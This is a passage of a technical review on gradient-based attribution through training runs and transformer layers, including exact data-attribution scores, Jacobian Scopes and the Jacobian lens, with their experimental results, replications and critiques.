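The leading mode may do worse because it shows which changes persist, while the difference between the two groups of texts reflects repetition directly. Non-normality could add to the problem. Repeatedly applying $J$ finds a right eigenvector, which is the form a lasting change eventually takes, but the left eigenvector gives the change to the feedback that has the greatest lasting effect. The two are identical when the Jacobian is symmetric, as Zhang and colleagues assume, but perpendicular in Buehlmaier's two-by-two example. Subtracting the right eigenvector in that example would leave the more influential coordinate untouched.

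## Attribution through an entire training run

A training run is also a recurrent computation. Its state is the network's parameters, each step is one update by the optimizer, and its inputs are batches of training examples. We can therefore use gradient attribution to ask which training examples caused a particular prediction. The backward pass goes through every update, often hundreds or thousands of them, so this is a demanding test of the claim that long products ruin attributions.

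### Differentiating through the optimizer

Give each training example $i$ a data weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss $\ell_i$. Ordinary training sets every $w_i$ to 1, and setting one to 0 removes that example. With learning rate $\eta_t$ and batch $B_t$, plain gradient descent updates the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t) .$$

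The query $\varphi$ is usually the trained network's loss on one test example. The backward pass starts from $\Delta_T = \nabla\varphi(\theta_T)$ and repeats

$$\Delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_{t+1} ,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the batch loss. Whenever the pass reaches a batch that contains example $i$, it adds $-\eta_t \nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)^\top \Delta_{t+1}$ to that example's score. The total is the derivative of the query with respect to $w_i$. To predict how the query would change if one removed a set of examples and retrained, one adds up their scores and reverses the sign.

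The backward pass needs the states of the run in reverse order, and storing them all would take terabytes even for a toy digit classifier. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY. It saves a few states and reruns training from them to recreate the rest, so its memory use grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

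The Jacobian of one step, $I - \eta_t H_t$, shows why many steps need not cause much distortion. Along a direction with constant curvature $h$, each step multiplies a change by $1-\eta h$. The table uses $\eta = 0.1$ and 2,000 steps. The last column assumes that the example's gradient along the direction is the same at every step, which gives a total gain of $\big(1-(1-\eta h)^T\big)/h$.

| Curvature | Gain for the starting parameters | Gain for a training example |
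|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 \times 10^{-92}$ | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 86 |
| 0 | 1 | 200 |
| −0.01 | 7.4 | 638 |

Along a flat direction, a change to the starting parameters is the same size after 2,000 steps. Across directions, the gains for the starting parameters differ by a factor of more than $10^{92}$, but those for a training example differ by a factor of only 638, because training keeps using the example, just as a loop that rereads its input keeps using the puzzle. When the curvature $h$ is positive, the example's gain approaches $1/h$ as training continues. This limit is the classical influence function, which uses the inverse Hessian of the final network. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, prove a version of it for randomized training under certain assumptions.

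### Exploding gradients in earlier experiments

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) made the case for pessimism with three systems: a simulated walking robot controlled by a neural network, a learned optimizer (itself a small network) that trained digit classifiers, and a simulation that packed disks of two sizes into a box. In each system, the loss averaged over random variations changed smoothly with the parameters. But the variance of the gradients across those variations grew rapidly with the number of steps, and exponentially at some settings of the robot and the optimizer. When the variance grows exponentially, averaging enough samples to offset it soon becomes impractical.

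The learned optimizer example is the closest to data attribution because its gradient also goes through a training run. But Metz and colleagues chose the starting point and direction from ten candidates to show the instability, and many other directions gave smooth results.

Metz and colleagues traced the explosion to the Jacobians by comparing two controllers for the robot. One had ordinary random weights, and the other had the same weights multiplied by 0.01. With the first, many eigenvalues of the single-step Jacobians had magnitudes above 1, and both the largest eigenvalue of their product and the gradient grew exponentially. With the second, many eigenvalues were close to 1 and the gradient did not explode. The simulator and the number of steps were the same, so length alone did not cause the explosion. The experiment covers only the gradient's size, because they did not compare gradient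 directions for different queries.

### Removing examples and retraining

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used REPLAY to compute exact scores. They tested these scores by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining with the same starting parameters and data order, and recording the loss on each test example. They measured success by the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses across subsets, averaged over test examples.

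For an image classifier trained for 600 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, the exact scores reached a correlation of 0.96 with 1% of the data removed. Two established approximations, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached at most about 0.25. TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters, and EK-FAC approximates the Hessian. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the exact scores reached 0.97 and the approximations did no better than chance. The exact scores became less accurate as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, as expected when a derivative is used to predict the effect of larger changes.

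Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues reproduced the result in *Bergson* (2026), using a separate implementation and fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The exact scores had a correlation of 0.983 over 400 retrained models, compared with 0.387 for the best approximation. They also scored individual tokens in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model for their effect on answers to biosecurity questions. Removing the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. *GUILD* (2026) uses the same method to score the demonstrations from which a robot learns.

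These correlations describe one run with its randomness held fixed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that retraining normally involves new random choices, so an example's effect is a change in the distribution of possible networks. In a small regression problem, they found an example whose removal hardly moved the average prediction but made retrained networks disagree much more with one another. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging their scores over several runs can predict the average effect of a removal. Holding the randomness fixed is appropriate for determining what caused this particular network's prediction.

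### Smooth and unstable training runs

The exact scores work only if the training procedure is smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights change the derivative only slightly. Many ordinary procedures are not smooth, and Engstrom and colleagues found that differentiating through standard training often gave infinite values.

To find better procedures, the researchers trained a network three times, shifting the training data a little further in the same direction each time. They checked whether each parameter moved the same way between the first and second runs as between the second and third, giving more weight to parameters that moved further. This measure runs from −1 to 1. Wider layers, normalization before the activation function instead of after it, and a scaled-down final output all raised it. These changes slightly reduced accuracy and, like gradient flossing, produce a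 different network.

Some of the instability comes from the beginning of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical image classifiers on the same batches after perturbing one of them. Changing a single parameter at the start led the two networks to different solutions, with a region of higher loss between them. The same perturbation had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Pre-trained networks were far more stable still, although additional pre-training made some language models less stable.

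This could explain why a workaround by Ilyas and Engstrom succeeds. They found that training for a few hundred steps before starting the attribution is enough to make a run smooth. The attribution then leaves out the examples' effects during those steps. Kwok and colleagues did not compute attributions, so their results don't contradict the removal tests, but the results are a good reason not to generalize from those tests to standard training from random parameters. Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the two networks did not grow exponentially, although a linear approximation would predict exponential growth, so a large early effect is not enough to establish chaos throughout training.

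The optimizer's settings also matter. A toy model in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) becomes chaotic when the learning rate is large enough. The Adam optimizer divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, and Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside the square root in that estimate to keep the derivative from exploding. Quirke and colleagues describe this constant as sensitive, and the documentation for their software library, Bergson, lists the need for smooth training as a limitation.

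### Directions that training leaves alone

The removal tests show that the scores are faithful, but they can still collapse onto a few directions, as in the two-memory network. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured the long product directly. They differentiated the final parameters of a small digit classifier with respect to its initial ones, through 25 passes over the data, and computed all 4,810 singular values of the resulting Jacobian.

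About 3,000 of the values were very close to 1. Roughly 500 were larger, some by orders of magnitude, and about 750 were smaller. For the values near 1, the input and output directions were almost identical, so training barely altered changes along these directions. Belrose and Scherlis call them the bulk. They found the same concentration near 1 in a network with 61,706 parameters, but it almost disappeared when they trained on random noise instead of images.

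They also changed the initial parameters and retrained. Along a typical bulk direction, the derivative predicted the result for changes of every size from 0.001 to 1,000. Along the most amplified direction, it stopped predicting the result once the change reached a size somewhere between 0.1 and 1. The derivative is therefore least reliable in the direction that would dominate a collapsed attribution.

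Moving the trained parameters along bulk directions had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary test images, although it did affect predictions for white noise and for images with inverted colours. This suggests that the gradient of an ordinary query overlaps very little with the bulk, so the bulk's 3,000 equal gains probably do little to keep attributions for ordinary queries distinct. Most of the gradient would instead pass through the other directions, where the gains are very unequal. The parameters also moved little along the bulk during training, which means that the training examples hardly push them in those directions either. Belrose and Scherlis measured the spectrum but did not compare gradients for different outputs, so ordinary queries may collapse even though most of the parameter space does not.

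### Comparing hundreds of predictions

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers wanted to attribute many predictions without a separate backward pass for each. To check their shortcuts, they first computed the exact scores for up to 1,000 test images through a 2,000-step CIFAR-10 training run. They then tested how well a few directions could approximate all the scores. If the attributions had collapsed, one direction would have been nearly enough.

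For 500 test images, the table compares the directions that best preserve the total squared size of the scores with those that best preserve each query's own direction. The correlations come from removing 1% of the data and retraining.

| Directions kept | Chosen to preserve | Share of total squared size | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Total size | 80% | 0.23 |
| 50 | Each query's direction | 26% | 0.39 |
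| 100 | Total size | 98% | 0.34 |
| 100 | Each query's direction | 40% | 0.52 |
| 500 | Everything | 100% | 0.91 |

Even the best 50 directions reach less than half of the full correlation. By a rough calculation, they contain about 19% of a typical query's squared length, compared with the 10% they would contain if the 500 attributions were perpendicular. The remaining directions can't be numerical noise, because the predictions get much worse without them. A language model fine-tuned for 256 steps gave a similar result, with a correlation of 0.46 from 50 directions and 0.995 from all 500.

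The 80% in the first row arises because the queries' attribution vectors differ so much in length, though it could easily be mistaken for collapse. Across 1,000 images, the lengths spanned 8.6 orders of magnitude, and the longest quarter of the vectors held 99.2% of the total squared length. An effective rank computed from the raw scores would mainly describe that quarter.

The differences in attribution size existed before the backward pass began. Ranking the queries by the length of their starting gradients gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size of their final attributions, with a correlation of 0.999. Some starting gradients were probably small because a network has almost no loss gradient for an image it already classifies confidently. The small attributions were nearly as faithful as the large ones, with correlations of 0.88 in the smallest quarter and 0.92 in the largest.

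These runs show that thousands of steps are not enough by themselves to make all attributions alike. This is consistent with the mathematics of long products, which predicts collapse only when the same directions keep growing relative to the others. In the small networks, many directions passed through training nearly unchanged, but that probably isn't why the attributions of ordinary predictions stayed distinct.

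Short paths may be part of the explanation. In the CIFAR-10 run, every example appeared in each of 20 passes over the data, so each had at least one path of no more than 100 steps to the output. However, the learning rate fell to zero by the end, and the last pass accounts for only about 0.3% of the summed learning rates. One could isolate the long product by giving examples extra weight at a single early step and comparing the resulting scores across queries. Engstrom and colleagues use single-step weights of this kind to select training data, but Chen and colleagues weighted each example throughout the run.

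## Language models reading a prompt

A transformer language model processes its whole prompt at once. It keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream at that position, and each layer adds to every vector. Attention adds information copied from earlier tokens, and an MLP adds an output computed from each vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a logit for every possible next token. $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary.

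In a recurrent network, information from the first of 1,000 tokens has to persist through about 1,000 updates. The last token in a transformer can attend to the first one directly, so the number of Jacobians multiplied in sequence grows with the number of layers, not the length of the prompt.

### Short routes between distant tokens

Let $J_\ell^{(r,s)}$ be the derivative of the vector at position $r$ after layer $\ell$ with respect to the vector at position $s$ before it. In a model with $L$ layers, a small change to token $t$ reaches the last position $n$ through

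$$P_t = \sum_{t \le s_1 \le \dots \le s_{L-1} \le n} J_L^{(n,\,s_{L-1})} \cdots J_2^{(s_2,\,s_1)}\, J_1^{(s_1,\,t)} .$$

Each term is one route through the network. At every layer, the route either stays at its current position or moves to a later one through attention. A longer prompt adds routes, but each still has exactly $L$ factors. With 32 layers, every route to the output has 32 matrices, whether it starts at the first token or the second-to-last. Running the same layers repeatedly, as the looped puzzle solvers do, or feeding generated tokens back into the model would lengthen the product.

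Long prompts can still weaken gradients. If a layer spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, each token gets a weight of 0.001, and the gradient that reaches it through the copied content is multiplied by that weight. But this shrinkage grows in proportion to the prompt's length, not exponentially. It also scales the whole gradient by a single number, so it doesn't turn different queries towards the same direction.

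Collapse also spreads differently across a prompt than through a recurrent network. In a recurrent network, once the gradients of two queries become proportional at one step, they stay proportional at every earlier step. This need not hold across the tokens of a prompt, because each token has its own matrix $P_t$. If every $P_t$ had rank one, two queries would get the same pattern within each token, but they could still rank the tokens differently, since each query might overlap most with a different token's output direction. The two maps would be copies of each other in every layer below some layer only if the gradients at all positions became proportional at that layer.

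### How many directions the layers keep

Multiplying just 32 matrices can lose most directions if the matrices stretch some directions much more than others. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed layer Jacobians for three language models and multiplied them through all the layers. The effective rank of the product was about 7 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, and about 6 for Gemma 4 E4B, whose vectors have 2,560. They used the entropy formula for effective rank but squared the singular values first, which gives lower numbers.

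In a third model, OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank was about 326 with the random starting weights and 42 after training, so most of the narrowing is learned. The difference may be larger, because the calculation kept at most 512 directions, which limited how high the untrained network's figure could be.

In Llama, the 64 output directions that a layer most amplifies overlap no more than chance would predict with the 64 input directions to which the next layer is most sensitive. The Sudoku models had similarly poor alignment between steps, which left open whether their products could still lose most of their directions. Llama's product does lose most of its directions, despite the poor alignment.

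The main cause of the collapse seems to be non-normality. Fernando and Guitchounts wrote each layer's average Jacobian as $Q(\Lambda + N)Q^*$, where $Q$ is unitary (it preserves lengths and angles), $\Lambda$ is diagonal and contains the eigenvalues, and $N$ is upper triangular and contains the non-normal part. They removed or doubled $N$ without changing the eigenvalues, and recomputed the effective rank of the whole product of Jacobians.

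| Model | Without $N$ | As trained | With $N$ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Replacing $N$ with random matrices of the same size raised Llama's effective rank to 216, so the rank depends on the structure of $N$, not just its size.

Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token's vector through each layer separately, so the token could attend only to itself. Their Jacobians therefore differ somewhat from those of a model reading a prompt. The product of these Jacobians covers only the route that stays at one position, and it gives the token all of its own attention, which it would normally share with others. They go too far in concluding that the effective rank limits how many independent features can travel from the input to the output. Small singular values are not zero, and information can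 also arrive from other tokens.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) includes the routes between tokens but changes the derivative by freezing the attention weights, the scale factors in the normalization layers and the nonlinear part of each activation function at their values for one prompt. The remaining computation is linear, so the final vector is the sum of each token's embedding (its input vector) multiplied by a matrix specific to that token. This sum reproduces the model's output with an error of about one part in a million. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices had extremely low rank in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and several of their leading output directions corresponded to likely next words such as "most".

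Golden notes that these matrices reproduce the output only for the exact prompt they were computed for. They divide up that output but don't predict how it would change if the prompt changed. Like the relevance rules for image classifiers, the method replaces the network's Jacobians with other matrices, so the low rank of those replacements is only indirect evidence about the gradient.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler count and reports higher figures, 57 for a Llama model and 139 for a Qwen model. It starts from an intermediate layer and counts the singular values that exceed a small fraction of the largest, such as 1%. Whether the right number is 7 or 139, gradients in these models use far fewer directions than are available, but different queries can still produce different gradients if they overlap with different surviving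 directions.

### Three queries about one prediction

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, score each token of a prompt by

$$\text{influence}_t = |P_t^\top v| ,$$

where $P_t$ now includes the model's final normalization and $v$ is a direction in the final vector. The score is the largest change along $v$, to first order, that a change of length one in the token's embedding can cause. One backward pass gives the scores of all the tokens.

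The direction $v$ is the query, and they propose three choices for it. Semantic Scope uses the row of $W_U$ for a chosen word, so it explains that word's logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small move changes the whole predicted distribution most. Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector, so it explains the vector's length. A longer vector scales up all the logits and makes the distribution more sharply peaked, so its length reflects the model's confidence.

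In one demonstration with a small Llama model, Semantic Scope attributed the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". This is consistent with the gradient still depending on the query, but a single example is little evidence of how often that happens.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a collection of stories whose last word is hard to guess without the full context, and 1,000 German texts with English translations. In each passage, they replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct final word fell. A larger fall means the method found tokens that mattered more to the prediction. The table shows the average fall for three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

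| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.19 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.20 |

Every gradient method did far better than random deletion. A fall of 1.32 leaves the word with about 27% of its previous probability, while a fall of 0.26 leaves it with about 77%. So gradients through a whole language model can identify tokens whose removal matters, even though removing a token is a large change.

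The differences between the gradient methods are much smaller. One of the scopes significantly outperformed the earlier methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. Of the other two, one was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better in the other, translation with Gemma-3 4B. The comparison slightly favours the scopes because it compares the best of three scopes with the better of two older methods, chosen on the same passages. The outcome also depends on how one deletes a token. When tokens were replaced with padding tokens instead of zeros, the ranking stayed the same for Llama and Qwen, but all the gradient methods performed almost equally on the smaller Gemma model.

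Integrated gradients should have an advantage with large changes, as it did in the one-unit latch. But its path from an all-zero prompt to the real one passes through inputs that don't resemble text. Liu and colleagues found that gradients near the all-zero prompt were very large and fell mostly on the first few tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, early tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever they contain. In the "liberal" example, the effect hid the contribution of "Columbia".

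### Why one Fisher direction is enough

Fisher Scope keeps only one direction, which might sound like another case of collapse onto a leading singular direction. It has a different origin. Let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities. The Fisher information matrix is

$$F = W_U^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W_U ,$$

and a small change $\delta$ to the final vector moves the predicted distribution by about $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F \delta$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). The Fisher direction is the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. It depends only on the predicted probabilities and the unembedding matrix, so one can compute it without a single Jacobian. The leading singular directions of $P_t$ come from the layers between the prompt and the output.

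A model that hesitates between just two words shows the difference. If their probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$ and their rows in the unembedding matrix are $w_1$ and $w_2$, then

$$F = p(1-p)\,(w_1-w_2)(w_1-w_2)^\top .$$

This matrix has rank one however many directions the layers preserve, because a choice between two words leaves only one thing to change. With more candidate words, $F$ has more directions. To score a token by its effect on the whole distribution, one would use all of them:

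$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,|P_t^\top f_i|^2 ,$$

where the $f_i$ are the eigenvectors of $F$ and the $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. In the LAMBADA passages, the first eigenvalue made up about 37% of the total on average and the first ten about 65%. Yet including up to 256 directions improved the deletion results only slightly over using one.

Liu and colleagues also found it surprising that Fisher and Temperature Scope, which are computed without the correct word, usually find the tokens that matter for that word at least as well as methods that use it. They suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely words depend on. Partial collapse would produce the same result, because if all the matrices $P_t$ shared one output direction, every query would give the same ranking of tokens. In one case, the three scopes gave clearly different maps for the same prompt,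 which rules out complete collapse of this kind.

### When early numbers matter

For that prompt, Liu and colleagues converted a time series into two-digit numbers separated by commas and had a Llama model predict the next one. The series came from the Lorenz system, used earlier in the experiments on teacher forcing. The system swings irregularly between two regions, and similar stretches recur without repeating exactly. Temperature Scope gave high scores to earlier stretches, including distant ones, that resembled the numbers just before the end of the prompt. This fits a proposed explanation of such forecasts, in which the model finds the best match in the history and copies what came next.

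For Brownian motion, a random walk with no recurring patterns, the same method measured less influence from the early numbers than from the late ones. If distance alone weakened the gradient, the Lorenz series should have shown the same decline, but it did not. When a further experiment added a steady drift to the Lorenz series, so that its early values lay outside the range of the later ones, the influence of the early numbers fell.

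Even in a random walk, distance alone doesn't determine influence. One series had a sudden drop around position 100 and, by chance, a similar drop near the end of the prompt at position 360. Liu and colleagues think the model treated this coincidence as a pattern. The first few tokens also had higher scores than their content would explain, which they again attribute to attention sinks. These are individual examples without deletion tests, so they show that influence can depend on content, but not how accurate each map is.

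The choice of query also affected how much the scores for early inputs faded. On one Lorenz series, Fisher Scope gave early numbers weaker scores than Temperature Scope did. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the Fisher query covers the whole vocabulary, including words unrelated to the series. When the query was the correct next number, 84, Semantic Scope highlighted only the inputs that favoured 84 over neighbouring numbers. Faded scores may therefore reflect the choice of query rather than a loss of information in the backward pass.

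### Averaging Jacobians over a thousand prompts

All the attributions so far explain one output on one input. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method that averages over many inputs on purpose. The Jacobian lens, described by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is a way of reading a model's intermediate vectors as words. For each layer $\ell$, it uses the matrix

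$$\bar P_\ell = \Big\langle\, \partial h_{L,t'} \big/ \partial h_{\ell,t} \,\Big\rangle .$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. The angle brackets stand for an average over a thousand prompts, all starting positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from there on. To read a vector $h_\ell$, one skips the remaining layers and applies this matrix instead:

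$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\bar P_\ell h_\ell)\big) .$$

The highest-scoring words are those that $h_\ell$ would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later. A word's lens vector is $\bar P_\ell^\top w$, where $w$ is the word's row in $W_U$, written as a column. This is the backpropagated query $P^\top c$ with an average in place of a single Jacobian product.

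One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer, but it was among the top lens words at intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector's coordinates along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this kind of swap on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new intermediate in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The intermediate step probably has a causal role of its own, because swapping it took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. This difference is evidence against the possibility that the swap worked only because the lens vector for "ant" already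 contained some "6".

The readable part of a vector is small. Gurnee and colleagues approximated vectors by combining up to about 25 lens vectors with positive weights, and the combinations never accounted for more than 10% of the variance at a layer. In a separate test, they estimated the direction of an intermediate concept without the lens, then split it into a part that lens vectors could express and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder, even though the remainder had most of the variance.

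### What survives the average

In October 2026, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explained which directions such an average favours. They treat the layers as time steps, so that changes grow or shrink over $L-\ell$ steps as they do in a recurrent network, and the token positions as locations in space. Let $K$ be the Jacobian from one position to a position $\tau$ tokens later, in a context $c$ (a particular place in a particular text). For a direction $v$ of length one, they define

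$$a = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}|Kv|, \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\big|\mathbb{E}_\tau Kv\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}|Kv|}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}Kv\big|}{\mathbb{E}_c\big|\mathbb{E}_\tau Kv\big|} .$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later token, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is 1 if it points the same way in every context. When one multiplies the three, the denominators cancel:

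$$|\bar P_\ell\, v| = \rho_c\,\rho_\tau\,a .$$

The lens's leading singular direction maximizes this product. Each later one maximizes it among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

Each of the four directions below has a gain of 2 wherever it affects the output, so an ordinary gradient on a suitable prompt would show that gain. Only one of the directions still has a gain of 2 in the average.

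| Effect of the direction | $a$ | $\rho_\tau$ | $\rho_c$ | Gain in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same at every token and in every context | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Changes sign with every token | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes sign in half of all contexts | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Present in 1% of contexts, otherwise absent | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

The product formula is an identity, so no experiment could contradict it, but Ostrow and colleagues could test whether real models contain directions that score well on all three factors and still do so on new text. They fitted lenses on Wikipedia articles for four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, then measured the top 50 directions on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. All three factors declined steadily from the first direction to the last, and the lens directions were more coherent than random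 ones in every model.

Directions from three other methods showed much less order. One of these methods was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. PCA directions did have large magnitudes, and in the largest model they matched the lens in magnitude after the fifth direction. The test covered one layer per model and one range of token distances.

Ostrow and colleagues also trained small transformers to track several hidden quantities that differed in only one respect, such as how long each persisted. The lens generally ranked the quantities in the order the theory predicts. The ranking matched the theory less closely when a quantity's effect depended on context, because the transformers distinguished between contexts less than the ideal solution does.

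None of the three factors involves variance, which explains how the lens can pick out influential directions that make up little of a vector. Suppose activations vary ten times as widely along the table's third direction as along its first. The lens keeps only the first, which accounts for about 1% of the combined variance along the two. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the share of variance the lens keeps can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

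### A mean unlike its members

A mean Jacobian can differ greatly from every matrix in the average. Suppose the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ in half of all contexts and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$ in the other half. Each matrix has one dominant direction, with a singular-value ratio of 100, but their mean is 5.05 times the identity and has no dominant direction. Averaging can also create a collapse. If the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,2)$ in half of the contexts and $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,-2)$ in the rest, each matrix scales both directions by the same magnitude, but the mean is $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0)$, which has rank one.

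Ostrow and colleagues found this in real models too. They computed 768 Jacobians for each of their four models, using prompts in six languages as well as code, mathematics, recipes and other texts. In all four, the mean Jacobian had visibly different singular values and directions from the individual ones. The effective rank of a lens therefore doesn't show whether attributions collapse on a given prompt. The same caution applies to the experiments that rescaled the non-normal part of each layer, since they used average Jacobians.

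Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer another interpretation of the mean. If a model's intermediate vectors followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of its future final vectors:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),\,h)\;\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1} .$$

If the vectors were Gaussian, the lens would be a regression. Ostrow and colleagues object that the vectors in transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few entries that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The assumption matters even in one dimension. For $f(h)=h^3$, the average slope and the regression slope agree if $h$ is Gaussian. If $h$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, the average slope is 3 and the regression slope is 1. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this error and find that it is largest in early layers, which they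 suggest is why the lens works poorly there.

They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Some of these pairs link a token to itself or its neighbours, and others involve particular tokens that affect many later positions or are affected by many earlier ones. Averaging over only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians, instead of all positions, made the lens better at its purpose of revealing intermediate concepts.

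### A review and a failed replication

Anthropic invited an outside researcher to review the work publicly. The reviewer found the swap experiments convincing evidence that models store intermediate results in a form that many later computations can use. The reviewer was more cautious about the lens, calling it a crude approximation that would miss some concepts and produce false positives. For example, a concept with no single token in the vocabulary has no lens vector. The reviewer expected these errors to matter more when changing a model's state than when reading it, and judged the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on an open 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaging over only 25 prompts.

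The Jacobian lens did less well in another independent test, which compared it with the logit lens, an older method that applies $W_U$ directly to an intermediate vector, as if $\bar P_\ell$ were the identity. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium. Recovering the next token is not quite what the Jacobian lens is for, since an intermediate concept such as "spider" would count as an error. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, which is closer to its purpose, and fitting it on more text didn't help.

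Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text when fitting the lens improved the correct token's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, which was still much worse than with the logit lens. A few unusual positions can evidently distort the whole average.

Keeping only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries nearly collapsed the readout. Across 60 prompts, the lens produced only nine different top words, all common filler. It still scored well, and seemed to win at 7 of the 11 layers, because common words are often a good guess. As with the heat maps that marked the main object regardless of the class, a good score didn't show that the explanation depended on the question.

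The GPT-2 models have at most 355 million parameters, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on them. On a larger model, Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a small difference in the other direction. Between 61% and 94% of the network's depth, the Jacobian lens detected 25 prompts on which the model seemed to suppress an answer it had represented internally, compared with 21 for the logit lens, though the higher count isn't necessarily more accurate. The difference was clearer in early layers. At 16% of the depth, the Jacobian lens listed rival painters for a question about the Mona Lisa, while the logit lens showed nothing relevant.

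### Purpose or blind spot?

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts to isolate the model's general tendency to express a concept. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes that tendency with how the model uses the concept in that prompt. The lens is therefore meant to select shared, dominant directions, and the swaps show that some of those directions control the model's answers.

The same selection can hide what caused a particular answer. The third direction in the table above could determine the output in every context and still never appear in the lens. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", which changes how the model should treat everything that follows.

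In Anthropic's own experiments, the lens did not reveal one of Claude's computations. When Claude continued a text with fixed line lengths, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of the number of characters. Yet the lens showed almost no number words unless the model had to state the count or use it for something else. The lens can also suggest a false cause. While the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was among the top lens words. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

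Averaging may not explain either result, since the model could represent a character count in a form that matches no single word. The lens has another limitation in the model's late layers, where its readouts converge on the model's output and add little to it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

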